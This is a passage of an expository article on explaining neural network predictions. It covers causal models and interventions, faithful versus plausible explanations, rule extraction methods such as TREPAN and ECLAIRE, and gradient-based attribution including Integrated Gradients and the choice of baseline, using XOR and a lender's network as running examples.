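# Causal mappings and feature attribution as explanations of neural network predictions

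## What it means to explain a network's prediction

Explaining a neural network's prediction means saying, in terms a person can follow, why the network produced that output. Researchers call the wider field explainable artificial intelligence. It exists because nobody writes down the reasons for a network's outputs when building it. Engineers choose the network's general shape, and a training procedure then adjusts thousands or even billions of internal numbers, called weights, until the outputs fit a collection of examples. Anyone with access can read the weights, but they rarely reveal why a network refused one loan application and approved the next.

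People want to know the reasons for a prediction for different purposes. *Navigating Disagreement Among Criteria for Evaluating Explanation Faithfulness* (Shanklin, Němeček and Biega, 2026) gives the examples of a clinician who needs to know whether a diagnosis is based on medically relevant evidence and a developer looking for the irrelevant cue that caused an error. It also describes a legal requirement that lenders in the United States send rejected applicants a notice listing the "principal reasons", which must be the actual reasons for the decision.

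For most purposes a network is a function, which *Local Additive Feature Attribution* (Sarpong and Commey, 2026) writes as $f$. It takes a list of $d$ numbers, $x = (x_1, \dots, x_d)$, and returns a single number $f(x)$, such as the probability that a tumour is malignant. Each $x_i$ is a feature, such as a pixel, a word or a column of a table. Inside the network, the numbers pass through a series of layers. Each node in a layer computes a weighted sum of the previous layer's values, adds a constant and applies a fixed nonlinear function to the result. Some explanation methods examine these layers, while others only feed in inputs and record the outputs.

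A *local* explanation concerns a single input, such as why a lender's network refused a particular applicant. A *global* explanation concerns the whole function, such as how the network generally uses income and debt. The two can differ, since a postcode might make no difference to nearly all of the lender's decisions but still decide the outcome for one applicant near the borderline. Espinosa Zarlenga, Shams and Jamnik (2021) observe in *Efficient Decompositional Rule Extraction for Deep Neural Networks* that many popular methods offer only one of the two in their basic form. If-then rules can provide both, because the full list describes the network and the rule that an applicant satisfies explains the decision in that case.

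### Rules, scores and causal mappings

Suppose a network approves or refuses loans based on income, debt and postcode. Someone who wants to know *when* it approves a loan needs a rule set, which is a list of statements such as "IF income > 30,000 AND debt ≤ 5,000 THEN approve". Espinosa Zarlenga and colleagues use rules in which every condition compares one feature with a threshold, and a rule applies when all its conditions hold.

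Someone who wants to know *how much* each feature counted in one refusal needs attribution scores, one number per feature. Debt might get −0.4 and income +0.1, meaning that debt pushed the output down and income pushed it up a little. These scores depend on a comparison, because a feature can only push the output away from some other value the output might have had. Methods differ in the comparison they make. Sarpong and Commey cite work by Krishna and colleagues, who ran six attribution methods on four tasks and found that the methods' feature rankings for the same prediction had a median correlation below 0.5. Sarpong and Commey think that asking which method is correct is usually a badly posed question, since each method builds in a different idea of what it means for a feature to count.

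The remaining question is *what would change* if something were set differently, such as whether the applicant would have got the loan with no debt. A causal mapping answers such questions by translating the network, or its input-output behaviour, into variables linked by cause and effect. The variables may be only the inputs and the output. A more ambitious mapping also covers the inside of the network. For example, it might identify a group of nodes with the quantity "income minus debt" and predict how the decision would change if someone overwrote those nodes' values.

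### Observing and intervening

Setting a variable to a value differs from observing it at that value. A high thermometer reading is good evidence that a room is warm, but plunging the thermometer into cold water lowers the reading without cooling the room. *Reducing Causality to Functions with Structural Models* (2023) uses this case to explain why the causal arrow runs from temperature to reading. If the thermometer may have been put in cold water, a low reading is compatible with both a warm room and a cold one, so the reading cannot determine the temperature.

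Setting a variable from outside is called an *intervention*, and the standard notation for it is $do(X = x)$. Researchers use a *structural causal model* (SCM) to say precisely what an intervention does. *From Statistical to Causal Learning* (Schölkopf and von Kügelgen, 2022) defines an SCM as a set of equations, one for each variable, together with a probability distribution over noise terms. Each equation computes its variable from the variable's direct causes and a noise term that stands for everything the model leaves out. An intervention replaces the chosen variable's equation with a constant and leaves the others unchanged.

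Their two-variable example is enough to show the difference:

$$X := U_X, \qquad Y := 3X + U_Y$$

Here $U_X$ and $U_Y$ are independent noise terms, each following a bell curve with mean 0 and standard deviation 1. The sign := marks a one-way assignment, so $X$ helps determine $Y$ but $Y$ does not affect $X$. Suppose someone observes $Y = 6$. High values of $Y$ mostly come from high values of $X$, and the best guess for $X$ is 1.8. If someone instead sets $Y$ to 6, the second equation becomes $Y := 6$, the first is unchanged, and the average of $X$ remains 0. Whether one observes $X = 2$ or sets it, however, $Y$ averages 6, because $X$ has no causes in the model that we could learn about by observing it.

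An SCM also supports a more demanding question, about how a past case would have turned out if something had been different. If $X$ was 2 and $Y$ came out at 6.5, the noise $U_Y$ must have been 0.5, so $Y$ would have been exactly 3.5 had $X$ been 1 in that case. In a new case with $X$ set to 1, $Y$ would vary around an average of 3.

The computer scientist Judea Pearl arranged these questions on a ladder with three rungs: association, intervention and counterfactual. Joshi, Mueller and colleagues (2026), in *Causality is Key for Interpretability Claims to Generalise*, apply the ladder to research on language models and argue that published claims are often one rung higher than their evidence supports. For example, if a pattern of activity in one layer predicts when a model refuses harmful requests, researchers can read refusal from that layer, but they don't know that the layer produces it,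 because an earlier layer might cause both the pattern and the refusal. If they overwrite the activity and refusals change, they have shown that the overwriting works on the prompts they tried, but they may still not have found *the* mechanism, and the effect may fail on new prompts.

### Causes in the model and causes in the world

Interventions in the world can be expensive, slow or unethical, but intervening on a network's input only requires changing a number and running the network again. *Neural Network Attributions* (2019) treats the network itself as an SCM, in which the inputs are causes and the output is their effect. This gives genuine causal facts about the network, but not about the world. Suppose a network predicts room temperature from a thermometer's reading. Raising the reading in the input always raises the prediction, because the network computes the prediction from the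 reading. It doesn't warm the room, because there the temperature causes the reading.

A feature can help predict an outcome without causing it, so predictive features are easily mistaken for causes. Schölkopf and von Kügelgen give the example of two genes that correlate equally strongly with a trait. Gene A causes the trait, while gene B only shares a common cause, or confounder, with it. Either gene can be used to predict the trait, but knocking out gene A lowers it and knocking out gene B has no effect on it.

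Flaxman, Carr and colleagues (2026), in *FADO*, built five small SCMs to show how far the two kinds of dependence can diverge. They generated data from each, trained a standard predictor made of decision trees, and scored its features with SHAP, a widely used attribution method. Against these scores they set an estimate of each feature's effect on the real outcome:

$$E[Y \mid do(X_i = +1)] - E[Y \mid do(X_i = -1)]$$

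A feature's causal effect here is the change in the average outcome when someone moves the feature from one standard deviation below its mean to one above. In one of the structural causal models (SCMs), the outcome causes the feature, much as a disease causes a symptom. The feature gets a high attribution score, but changing it would not affect the outcome. The same happens with a feature caused jointly by the outcome and something else.

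A feature can also get a low score even though it affects the outcome. In another of the five SCMs, one feature affects the outcome only through a second feature, which is also an input to the predictor. The gas grill example in the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Causal Models* (2018) has this structure, because the knob affects the meat only through the flame. If the flame is an input, the predictor doesn't need the knob, so the knob gets a low score, although turning it would change how the meat cooks.

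SHAP's attributions were correct in all of these cases, since the predictor did rely on the symptom and did not use the knob. Which answer someone needs depends on how they will use it. An auditor checking whether a lender's network relies on postcodes needs to know about the network, whether or not that reliance makes sense, while a doctor deciding what to treat needs to know about the patient. A developer may want both answers, since, as Flaxman and colleagues point out, a difference between them can reveal that a model relies on a non-causal association. A narrower version of this choice arises within attribution when features are correlated. *True to the Model or True to the Data?* (2020) examines two applications and concludes that neither of the two usual ways of handling correlated features is right in general.

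### Faithful and plausible explanations

Jacovi and Goldberg (2020), in *Towards Faithfully Interpretable NLP Systems*, distinguish two properties of explanations that earlier work often conflated. An explanation is *plausible* if people find it convincing, and *faithful* if it accurately reflects how the model arrived at its output. Jacovi and Goldberg give the example of a judge who sees a model's prediction that a defendant will reoffend, along with an explanation, and takes the explanation to be the model's actual reasoning. A plausible but unfaithful explanation may be worse here than an obviously bad one, because the judge will act on it.

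People's ratings of explanations can only measure plausibility, because raters who understood the model well enough to judge whether an explanation reflects how it works would not need the explanation. Checking whether users make better decisions doesn't test this either. Jacovi and Goldberg imagine a system that highlights random meaningful words when the model is right and random punctuation marks when it is wrong. Users would soon trust the sensible-looking highlights and their results would improve, although the highlights have nothing to do with how the model works.

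Jacovi and Goldberg doubted that any explanation would ever be perfectly faithful. An explanation approximates the model, so it must lose something, and a determined critic will always find an input that exposes the loss. They asked instead for measures of how faithful an explanation is. For rule sets, one partial measure is fidelity, the share of inputs on which the rules give the same prediction as the network. How to measure faithfulness in general is still unsettled. Shanklin and colleagues prove that established formal measures can rank the same two explanations in opposite orders. *Enhancing Understanding of Language Models with Varied Explanations* (2026), a thesis, calls faithfulness an open validation problem. It considers the problem pressing for language models, whose explanations of themselves can be fluent and persuasive while missing the computations that influenced the output.

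### An example with a known answer

One way around the difficulty is to test explanations on a problem whose answer is known in advance. Espinosa Zarlenga and colleagues used one that researchers on feature selection had long favoured, and Trieu and Son (2026), in *xDNN(ASP)*, used it again for a system that turns networks into logic programs. Each input consists of ten numbers, which a random generator picks independently and uniformly between 0 and 1. The label is

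$$y = \mathrm{round}(x_1) \oplus \mathrm{round}(x_2)$$

where ⊕ stands for exclusive or, XOR for short. The label is 1 exactly when one of the first two numbers, but not both, rounds to 1. The other eight numbers are noise.

| | $x_2$ below 0.5 | $x_2$ above 0.5 |
|---|---|---|
| **$x_1$ below 0.5** | 0 | 1 |
| **$x_1$ above 0.5** | 1 | 0 |

The label depends only on $x_1$ and $x_2$, and neither feature alone gives any information about it. With no information, the probability that the label is 1 is one half. Learning that $x_1$ is 0.9 leaves it at one half, because the label then depends entirely on $x_2$. Setting $x_1$ to 0.9 has the same result, since the inputs share no causes and observing one gives no information about the others. $x_1$ therefore looks as useless as $x_7$ when the features are examined one at a time, even though moving $x_1$ across 0.5 flips the label at every input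 and moving $x_7$ never does.

The correct rule set is therefore short, with one rule for each cell of the table. The correct causal account, that the label depends jointly on $x_1$ and $x_2$ and on nothing else, is just as simple. Scores are harder to assign. The eight noise features should get zero, but the split of credit between $x_1$ and $x_2$ depends on which input is used for comparison. Take an input with $x_1 = 0.9$ and $x_2 = 0.2$, whose label is 1. Compared with an input of all zeros, only $x_1$ has a different rounded value, so it seems that $x_1$ should get all the credit. Compared with an input of all ones, only $x_2$ differs, so it seems that $x_2$ should get all the credit. Jacovi and Goldberg note that methods which highlight parts of an input tend to assume that the parts contribute independently. XOR violates that assumption because a high $x_1$ raises the label when $x_2$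 is low and lowers it when $x_2$ is high.

The known answer describes the labelling formula, however, and a network trained on the labels only approximates that formula. Espinosa Zarlenga and colleagues generated 1,000 examples and trained a network with hidden layers of 64, 32 and 16 nodes, which reached 96.6% accuracy on examples held back from training. The network therefore departs from the formula on roughly one input in thirty. It may have learned a threshold slightly above or below 0.5, or a weak dependence on one of the noise features. A small score for $x_7$ could therefore be an error in the explanation or an accurate reflection of an error in the network.

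## How rules are extracted from a network, and what they leave out

Someone who has a network trained on XOR but doesn't know the formula must recover its four rules from the network's weights or behaviour. *Rule-Extraction Methods from Feedforward Neural Networks* (El Mekkaoui, Benabbou and Berrado, 2023) reviews 89 papers that propose ways to do this. The first appeared in 1988, and many more followed in the 1990s. Interest then declined until the opacity of neural networks became a pressing concern again.

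### Working from outside or inside the network

*Survey and critique of techniques for extracting rules* (Andrews, Diederich and Tickle, 1995) proposed the taxonomy that most later surveys have followed. It compares methods by the form of their rules, how much they use the network's internal structure, which network designs and training procedures they can handle, how good the rules are, and how much computation they need. *Truth will come to light* (Tickle, Andrews and colleagues, 1998) extended the taxonomy to further types of network and called for a consistent theory of what had until recently been "a disparate collection of empirical results".

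Later surveys classify rule-extraction methods mainly by how much they use the network's internal structure. A *pedagogical* method treats the network as a black box and fits rules to its inputs and outputs. A *decompositional* method extracts rules for the hidden and output nodes, then combines them into rules that link the inputs to the prediction. An *eclectic* method mixes the two by examining the hidden nodes but extracting rules directly from inputs to outputs.

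A pedagogical method works on any model, but it doesn't use the intermediate quantities the network has learned to compute. Decompositional methods can use them, though for a long time most worked only on networks with a single hidden layer. Several early ones also assumed that each hidden node behaves roughly like an on-off switch.

El Mekkaoui and colleagues list fidelity and accuracy among the usual measures of rule quality. Accuracy is how often the rules predict the true label. Researchers usually judge comprehensibility by counting the rules and the conditions in each. A set of 9,000 rules is certainly hard to follow, though a small set can be too.

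### Querying the network with TREPAN

TREPAN, a pedagogical method from the mid-1990s, turns a network into a decision tree. A decision tree is a flowchart of questions about the features, and each path from the first question to a final answer is an if-then rule. Ordinary tree-building divides the remaining examples at every question, so the lowest questions are based on very few. In *Extracting Tree-Structured Representations of Trained Networks*, Craven and Shavlik set out to overcome this weakness. Because a trained network can label any input, TREPAN could generate new inputs that fitted the answers so far and use the network to label them. It considered at least 1,000 inputs before choosing each question.

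TREPAN first extends the tree at the branch where doing so could most reduce disagreement with the network. It scores each unfinished branch by multiplying the share of inputs that reach it by the share of those inputs on which the tree and the network disagree. A branch that 30% of inputs reach, with disagreement on 20% of them, scores 0.06, so it is extended before a branch that 5% reach, with disagreement on half of them, which scores 0.025. TREPAN's questions can also take the form "do at least two of these three conditions hold?", which an ordinary tree would need several questions to express.

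Craven and Shavlik tested TREPAN on heart disease, voting records in the US Congress and two DNA tasks. With at most 15 questions, the trees agreed with the networks on 85.7% to 95.9% of test examples. They were also more accurate than trees learned directly from the data. On heart disease, for instance, TREPAN's trees were right 81.8% of the time, against 71.0% for a standard tree-learner and 84.5% for the networks.

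However, TREPAN's invented inputs are not always realistic, because it draws each feature separately, according to how often its values occur in the training data, and ignores correlations between features. For the lender's network, it might invent an applicant with a tiny income and an enormous debt. The network's output for that applicant would then help shape the tree, even if no such person ever applies.

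### Rewriting hidden layers as rules about inputs

DeepRED, which Zilke, Loza Mencía and Janssen published in 2016, extended decompositional extraction to networks with many layers. It starts at the last hidden layer, where a decision tree yields rules such as "IF node 1 > 0.3 AND node 2 ≤ 0.7 THEN approve". It then replaces each condition with rules about the previous layer, and repeats this until the rules refer only to the inputs.

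The number of rules grows quickly because DeepRED replaces the conditions one at a time. Suppose a rule has three conditions, and each holds in four alternative situations in the previous layer. Each combination of situations needs its own rule, so one rule becomes 4 × 4 × 4 = 64 rules. With ten conditions, it would become more than a million. The new rules are also longer, and DeepRED must expand each of their conditions again at the next layer.

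ECLAIRE, the algorithm that Espinosa Zarlenga and colleagues introduced in 2021, avoids this multiplication by replacing whole premises:

1. Run the network on the training inputs, and record its predictions and the activity of every hidden layer.
2. For each hidden layer separately, fit a decision tree that predicts the network's output from that layer's activity, and read off the rules.
3. For each of these rules, mark every training input "yes" if it satisfies the whole premise and "no" otherwise.
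4. Fit a second tree that predicts the yes or no from the original features. Each path that ends in "yes" becomes a rule about features, with the same conclusion as the rule it replaces.
5. Pool the rules from all the layers. To classify a new input, take a majority vote among the rules that apply, or use a default label if none does.

The three-condition rule now needs only a single second tree. If four of that tree's paths end in "yes", ECLAIRE adds four rules where DeepRED would add 64. A tree built from $N$ examples has at most $N$ paths, so each layer yields at most $N$ rules. Each of those becomes at most $N$ rules about features, so a network with $d$ hidden layers yields at most $dN^2$ rules in total. Espinosa Zarlenga and colleagues proved that ECLAIRE's running time grows as $dN^3m$ when it uses the tree-learner C5.0, where $m$ is the largest number of values in any layer. DeepRED's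 running time grows exponentially.

The XOR example shows how hidden layers can help by splitting a problem into parts that a tree can learn. A tree-learner picks the question that best separates the labels, but no question about a single feature separates the XOR labels at all. If a hidden node is active only when $x_1$ is high and $x_2$ is low, a rule with that node's activity as its premise is easier to translate. The premise never holds when $x_1$ is low, so a question about $x_1$ is immediately informative.

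Espinosa Zarlenga and colleagues compared ECLAIRE with an updated version of DeepRED and with a pedagogical baseline, which fitted a C5.0 tree to the network's predictions on the training inputs. The table gives the average fidelity and then the average number of rules for three of their tasks.

| | XOR | Breast cancer | Letters |
|---|---|---|---|
| **Pedagogical tree** | 53%, no rules found | 93.0%, 22 rules | 60.3%, 468 rules |
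| **DeepRED** | 88.1%, 9,150 rules | 92.3%, 4,141 rules | 4.1%, 16,203 rules |
| **ECLAIRE** | 91.4%, 87 rules | 94.7%, 48 rules | 55.7%, 1,219 rules |

On XOR, the pedagogical tree did no better than always predicting the more common label. Other black-box methods might do better, because this baseline only relabelled the existing 1,000 examples, whereas TREPAN also tests the network on new inputs. ECLAIRE took about 4 seconds and DeepRED took 391. ECLAIRE's rules rarely mentioned the eight noise features, while many of DeepRED's relied heavily on them. However, ECLAIRE produced 87 rules for a function that can be described in four.

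In the breast cancer task, the network used the activity of 1,000 genes to predict whether a tumour was ER-positive, which matters for treatment. ECLAIRE had the highest fidelity, but the pedagogical tree came within two percentage points of it with fewer than half as many rules. Looking inside the network helped much less here than on XOR.

In a test on recognising the 26 letters of the alphabet, the network was right 95% of the time, but ECLAIRE's rules matched it on only 55.7% of inputs, less often than the pedagogical tree's did. DeepRED did little better than guessing. Espinosa Zarlenga and colleagues think the number of classes caused ECLAIRE's low fidelity. With so many, only a few inputs satisfy any one premise, so the second tree learns from examples that are nearly all marked "no". When ECLAIRE treated the input features as an extra layer, its fidelity rose to 64.7%.

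All these figures probably somewhat overstate how well the methods perform, because each one comes from the setting that did best on the test data. *Bern2Edge* (2026), which compiles networks for small devices, still uses one of ECLAIRE's reference networks and ECLAIRE's published results as a baseline for rule extraction.

### Checking a rule on every input

High fidelity on test examples doesn't guarantee that a rule holds for every possible input. Wurm (2025), in *Checking extracted rules in Neural Networks*, proved that checking this is co-NP-complete for networks of rectified linear units (ReLUs), a common type of node that outputs its weighted sum if that is positive and zero otherwise. A problem is in co-NP if every "no" answer has a short proof that a computer can check quickly, such as a counterexample to a false rule. "Complete" means that the problem is also at least as hard as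 any other in co-NP, and no known algorithm solves all such problems in a time that grows only polynomially with their size.

Wurm's proof turns 3SAT, a well-known logic problem, into a question about a rule. A 3SAT problem consists of clauses such as "a or b or not c", and the task is to decide whether any assignment of true or false to the variables satisfies all of them. Wurm builds a small network with one input per variable, where 0 means false and 1 means true. Each clause has a node that outputs 1 if the inputs satisfy the clause and 0 otherwise. The final node adds up the outputs of the $q$ clause nodes and subtracts $q - 1$, so it outputs 1 only if every clause is satisfied.

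The rule "IF every input is between 0 and 1 THEN the output is below 1" fails exactly when some true-or-false choice satisfies all the clauses. Allowing in-between inputs such as 0.7 doesn't change this, because if they brought the output to 1, rounding them would give a true-or-false choice that satisfies all the clauses. A fast method for checking rules would therefore also solve 3SAT quickly.

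This result concerns the worst case, and the rules people extract from real networks may be easier to check. *Prophecy* (2025), a tool that infers rules from which neurons are on or off, validates them statistically and can also use Marabou, a program for proving properties of networks. Wurm writes that nobody had previously attempted to verify extracted rules, but according to Craven and Shavlik, the earlier technique in Thrun's *Extracting Rules from Artificial Neural Networks with Distributed Representations* could check whether an "at least two of three" rule was consistent with a network.

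An exact check rejects a rule if it is wrong about the network's output on even one input, however well it describes the other cases. The four correct XOR rules together cover every input, and the trained network errs on about one input in thirty, so at least one of the four rules fails the check.

Wurm found a further limit that more computing power would not remove. A finite set of such rules can fix a ReLU network's numerical output for every input only if the network computes a constant. Any other ReLU network has a region where the output rises or falls smoothly, and there a rule can confine the output to a range but cannot specify its exact value at each input. Rules can fully describe which class a network chooses, but not a probability that changes gradually with income.

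### Rules for language models and rules by evolution

Most extraction methods describe a whole network at once, which is hardly feasible for a language model. In *Extracting Rule-Based Descriptions of Attention Features in Transformers*, Friedman, Bhaskar and colleagues (2025) instead wrote rules for small parts of GPT-2 small, an early language model. They studied its attention heads, the components that draw on earlier words while the model processes the current one. An auxiliary network first split each head's activity into many signals, only a few of which are active at a time. The paper calls these signals features, although they are internal to the model.

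Friedman and colleagues describe three kinds of rule. In a *skip-gram* rule, a pair of words with a gap between them activates a signal, as when the name of a Canadian city followed later by "speaks" promotes "English". An *absence* rule describes suppression, as when "Montreal" followed later by "speaks" suppresses "English". A *counting* rule depends on how often something occurs. To find skip-gram rules, they used the model's weights to select up to 10,000 promising pairs per signal, then ranked them.

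Around 100 skip-gram rules described most signals well, though they were less effective in later layers. The test was fairly easy, because the rules only had to distinguish the texts that activated a signal most strongly from texts that didn't activate it at all. The evidence for absence rules is more direct, because it comes from an intervention. One signal responds to web addresses, but judging by the weights, "twitter" seems to suppress it. Friedman and colleagues inserted suppressing words like this into texts and found that first-layer signals weakened, more so with each extra copy. A list of strongly activating texts would not have revealed this effect.

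In *NeuroRule*, Kodavanti, Shahrzad and Miikkulainen (2026) returned to the black-box approach but replaced tree-building with evolution. NeuroRule starts with a population of 100 rule sets and recombines and mutates them for 200 generations, favouring those that most often match the network's predictions. In a variant that also favoured rule sets with few conditions, the average number of conditions on a heart disease task fell from 132 to 7, with almost no loss of accuracy.

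Other researchers avoid extraction. *Łukasiewicz Neural Networks Extended* (2026) argues that approximating a finished network leaves an "irreducible fidelity gap", and proposes networks that one can read directly as logical formulas, exactly in some cases and with a measurable error in others. In *Symbols and Neurons* (2026), Stan, Sciavicco and Napoletano reviewed 273 studies on explaining deep learning with symbols. They found that work on extraction had levelled off, while work on designs that combine networks with symbolic reasoning had grown. Rule sets and decision trees remained the most common form of explanation, but few studies tested them on people.

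### What rules leave out

High fidelity on one set of inputs may not carry over to another. Kodavanti and colleagues trained a network on the middle 80% of a breast cancer dataset and held out the cases with extreme values. In the middle range, the network classified every case correctly and the rules NeuroRule extracted from it were right on 94.7%, so the rules matched the network on 94.7% of cases. On the extreme cases, the network's accuracy fell to 75.9%, while the rules' accuracy was 90.9%. The rules were more accurate than the network there but explained it less well, because a gap of 15 percentage points means they disagreed with it on at least 15% of the cases. Someone relying on the rules to learn where the network fails would miss many of its errors.

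A premise may also name a feature that accompanies the one the network uses. Suppose the lender's network refuses everyone from certain postcodes and nobody else, and these are exactly the people in the sample who earn 30,000 or less. The rule "IF income ≤ 30,000 THEN refuse" then has perfect fidelity, and an auditor checking it for reliance on postcodes would find none. Changing an applicant's income while keeping the postcode fixed would reveal the mistake, but extraction methods that only fit rules to recorded predictions don't run this test. When Kodavanti and colleagues rewarded short rule sets on the breast cancer data, the best-scoring sets had an average of 1.5 conditions and still matched the network on 94.7% of ordinary cases. Presumably many of the tumour measurements rise and fall together, so one or two can stand in for the rest.

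Even a rule set that matched the network on every input would not show how the network computes its answer. One XOR network might have a node for "$x_1$ high and $x_2$ low" and another for "$x_1$ low and $x_2$ high", and add them. Another network might have a node for "at least one is high" and one for "both are high", and subtract the second from the first. The same four rules describe both networks. But switching off the second node in each would make the first network wrong when only $x_2$ is high, and the second network wrong when both are high. ECLAIRE's rules don't distinguish these networks either, because they mention only input features, even though ECLAIRE uses the hidden layers to find them.

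Finally, the conditions in a premise have no weights. The rule "IF income > 30,000 AND debt ≤ 5,000 THEN approve" treats an applicant who earns 30,100 and owes nothing the same as one who earns 90,000 and owes 4,900. It doesn't show that the first nearly failed on income and the second on debt, or which feature affects the network's output more. NeuroRule attaches coefficients to its conclusions, but they determine how much a whole rule counts in the vote. Espinosa Zarlenga and colleagues measured importance by counting how many rules include each feature, which was enough to separate $x_1$ and $x_2$ from the noise. But this count is the same for every input, so it doesn't show how much $x_1$ contributed to a particular prediction.

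## Scoring inputs with gradients and backward passes

The simplest way to score a feature on a single prediction is to compute how fast the output changes as that feature rises slightly. This rate is the slope of the output with respect to the feature, written $\partial f / \partial x_i$. The list of slopes for all the features is the *gradient*. If the slope for debt is −3, raising debt by 0.01 lowers the output by about 0.03.

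Gradients take little computation. Training a network already requires slopes with respect to its weights, and a backward pass finds them all together by starting at the output and working back one layer at a time. Continuing the pass to the inputs gives the slope for every feature. Scoring all 10,000 pixels in an image takes one backward pass, whereas altering them one by one would take 10,000 runs of the network.

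In 2013, Simonyan and colleagues used gradients to draw *saliency maps*, which show how sensitive the score for a class such as "dog" is to each pixel. Each pixel's value on the map is the largest of the gradients for its red, green and blue channels, ignoring their signs (Wang, Zhang and colleagues, *Gradient based Feature Attribution in Explainable AI*, 2024).

A slope describes the function only very close to the input, so scores based on it can be misleading where the function is flat. *Axiomatic Attribution for Deep Networks* (Sundararajan, Taly and Yan, 2017) gives the example $f(x) = 1 - \mathrm{ReLU}(1 - x)$, which rises from 0 at $x = 0$ to 1 at $x = 1$ and then stays at 1. At $x = 2$ the slope is zero, so $x$ gets a score of zero, even though raising $x$ from 0 to 2 changes the output from 0 to 1.

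A network that has learned XOR well has the same problem, because its output is nearly flat except where $x_1$ or $x_2$ crosses 0.5. At $x_1 = 0.9$ and $x_2 = 0.2$, the slopes for the two features that determine the label may be as close to zero as the slopes for the noise features.

### Multiplying the gradient by the input

In a linear model such as $f(x) = 2x_1 - 3x_2$, a natural score for each feature is its weight times its value. *Gradient times input* extends this to networks by using the slope as the weight. Shrikumar, Greenside and Kundaje (2017), in *Learning Important Features Through Propagating Activation Differences*, point out that this amounts to comparing the input with an input of all zeros. The method doesn't fix the problem of flat functions, because the score is still zero wherever the slope is zero. Its scores can also jump suddenly. For a single node that computes $\mathrm{ReLU}(x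 - 10)$, the score of $x$ is 0 just below 10 and about 10 just above it, although the output barely changes.

A smooth version of XOR makes it easier to follow the arithmetic:

$$f(a, b) = a + b - 2ab$$

This function equals XOR whenever $a$ and $b$ are each 0 or 1. Its slopes are $1 - 2b$ for $a$ and $1 - 2a$ for $b$. At the input (1, 0), where the output is 1, the slopes are 1 and −1, and multiplying by the input gives scores of 1 and 0. At (1, 1) both slopes are −1, so both features score −1. These scores add up to −2, but the output is 0 at both (0, 0) and (1, 1), so there is no change to attribute to the features.

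### Integrated Gradients and its axioms

Sundararajan and colleagues proposed averaging the slope over a whole path instead of measuring it at one point. Their method, Integrated Gradients, starts from a baseline input $x'$ and moves in a straight line to the actual input $x$. The score of feature $i$ is its average slope along the way, multiplied by how far the feature moved:

$$\mathrm{IG}_i(x) = (x_i - x'_i) \int_0^1 \frac{\partial f\big(x' + \alpha (x - x')\big)}{\partial x_i} \, d\alpha$$

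Along the path from 0 to 2, the flat function above has a slope of 1 in the first half and 0 in the second. Multiplying the average slope of 0.5 by the distance of 2 gives $x$ a score of 1, the full change in the output.

In practice, a computer averages the slopes at evenly spaced points on the path. Sundararajan and colleagues found that 20 to 300 points usually brought the result within 5% of the exact value, though they used up to 1,000 for a translation network.

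They justified the method with *axioms*, which are properties that any attribution method should have. They turned to axioms because they could not find an experiment that separated a bad explanation from a good explanation of a badly behaved network. Three of the axioms matter most here:

- **Completeness:** the scores add up to $f(x) - f(x')$, the prediction minus the baseline prediction.
- **Sensitivity:** if the input and the baseline differ in only one feature and have different predictions, that feature gets a non-zero score. A companion axiom gives a score of zero to any feature that the function does not depend on.
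- **Implementation invariance:** two networks that give the same output for every input get the same scores, however they compute that output.

Integrated Gradients satisfies all three properties. Completeness holds because adding up the gradients along a path recovers the total change in the output. This also provides a simple test of whether the approximation used enough points. Implementation invariance holds because two networks that compute the same function have the same gradients, even if their layers differ.

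Other paths satisfy these axioms too, but they can give different scores. Take the smooth XOR function at (1, 1) with a baseline of (0, 0). If $a$ changes first, the output rises to 1 and then falls back to 0 when $b$ changes, so $a$ scores 1 and $b$ scores −1. Changing $b$ first reverses the scores. On the straight line both score 0. Sundararajan and colleagues proved that the straight line is the only single path that always gives equal scores to two interchangeable features with equal values. Averaging the scores over every order in which the features could change also gives such features equal scores, and produces Shapley values.

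Scores of zero for both features at (1, 1) are complete and symmetric, but they could suggest that the function ignored its inputs. In *CAFE*, Dejl, Ayoobi and colleagues (2023) found that gradient times input, Integrated Gradients and the two methods described below also gave both features zero in a small network that computes the opposite of XOR. Their own method totals positive and negative influences separately, and at its most sensitive setting it gave each feature both +1 and −1.

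Completeness doesn't limit the size of individual scores either. In another of their networks, Integrated Gradients gave one feature −5.66 and the other 5.77. The sum, 0.11, matched the change in the output, but the second feature could not have raised the output by more than 0.16 from its baseline value.

### The baseline is part of the question

The choice of baseline affects the scores at least as much as the choice of path. The table shows the Integrated Gradients scores for the smooth XOR function at the same input, (1, 0), with four baselines.

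| Baseline | Output at baseline | Score of $a$ | Score of $b$ |
|---|---|---|---|
| **(0, 0)** | 0 | 1 | 0 |
| **(1, 1)** | 0 | 0 | 1 |
| **(0.5, 0.5)** | 0.5 | 0.25 | 0.25 |
| **(0, 1)** | 1 | 0 | 0 |

From (0, 0), only $a$ changes, so it gets all the credit. From (0.5, 0.5), $a$ rises by 0.5 while the output's slope with respect to $a$ climbs steadily from 0 to 1. That slope averages 0.5, so $a$ scores 0.25. The input $b$ falls by 0.5 with an average slope of −0.5, so it also scores 0.25. The two scores add up to the output's rise from 0.5 to 1. From (0, 1), the output has no net rise to attribute to either input.

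None of these rows is more correct than the others. The first explains why the output is 1 rather than the 0 it would have been with both features low, and the third explains why it is 1 rather than undecided. The question "Why did the network predict 1?" is incomplete until someone chooses the alternative. For the lender's network, comparing a refused applicant with a typical approved one is more useful than comparing them with someone who has no income and no debt.

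Sundararajan and colleagues recommended a baseline that contains no signal and gives a prediction near zero, such as a black image. But with a black baseline, any black pixel in the input gets a score of zero, even if the network relies on its being black.

Choosing a baseline is harder for language models. They represent words as lists of numbers, and a common baseline sets all of these numbers to zero. According to *Jacobian Scopes* (2026), the path from this baseline to the actual input passes through inputs unlike any in the training data, and the slopes there are large enough to dominate the average. In one example, words early in the text got such high scores that they obscured "Columbia", the word that mattered most.

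*Scaling Inherently Interpretable Language Models* (2026) describes the baseline, not the algorithm, as the core of its attribution method. Its model was trained to fill in hidden words and learned to treat the placeholder for a hidden word as missing information, so the placeholder is a natural baseline. Models trained only to predict the next word have no such placeholder.

### The dispute over a product

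In *Neural Network Attributions*, Chattopadhyay and colleagues objected to how Integrated Gradients scores the simple function $f(a, b) = ab$. They used the baseline (2, 2) and compared two inputs with the same value of $a$. The exact scores are:

| Input | Change in output | Score of $a$ | Score of $b$ |
|---|---|---|---|
| **(3, 5)** | 4 to 15 | 3.5 | 7.5 |
| **(3, 100)** | 4 to 300 | 51 | 245 |

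They called this misleading. In both cases $a$ is 3 and its baseline is 2, yet its score rises from 3.5 to 51. Only $b$ differs between the inputs, so they argued that $b$ should get all the credit for the difference in output.

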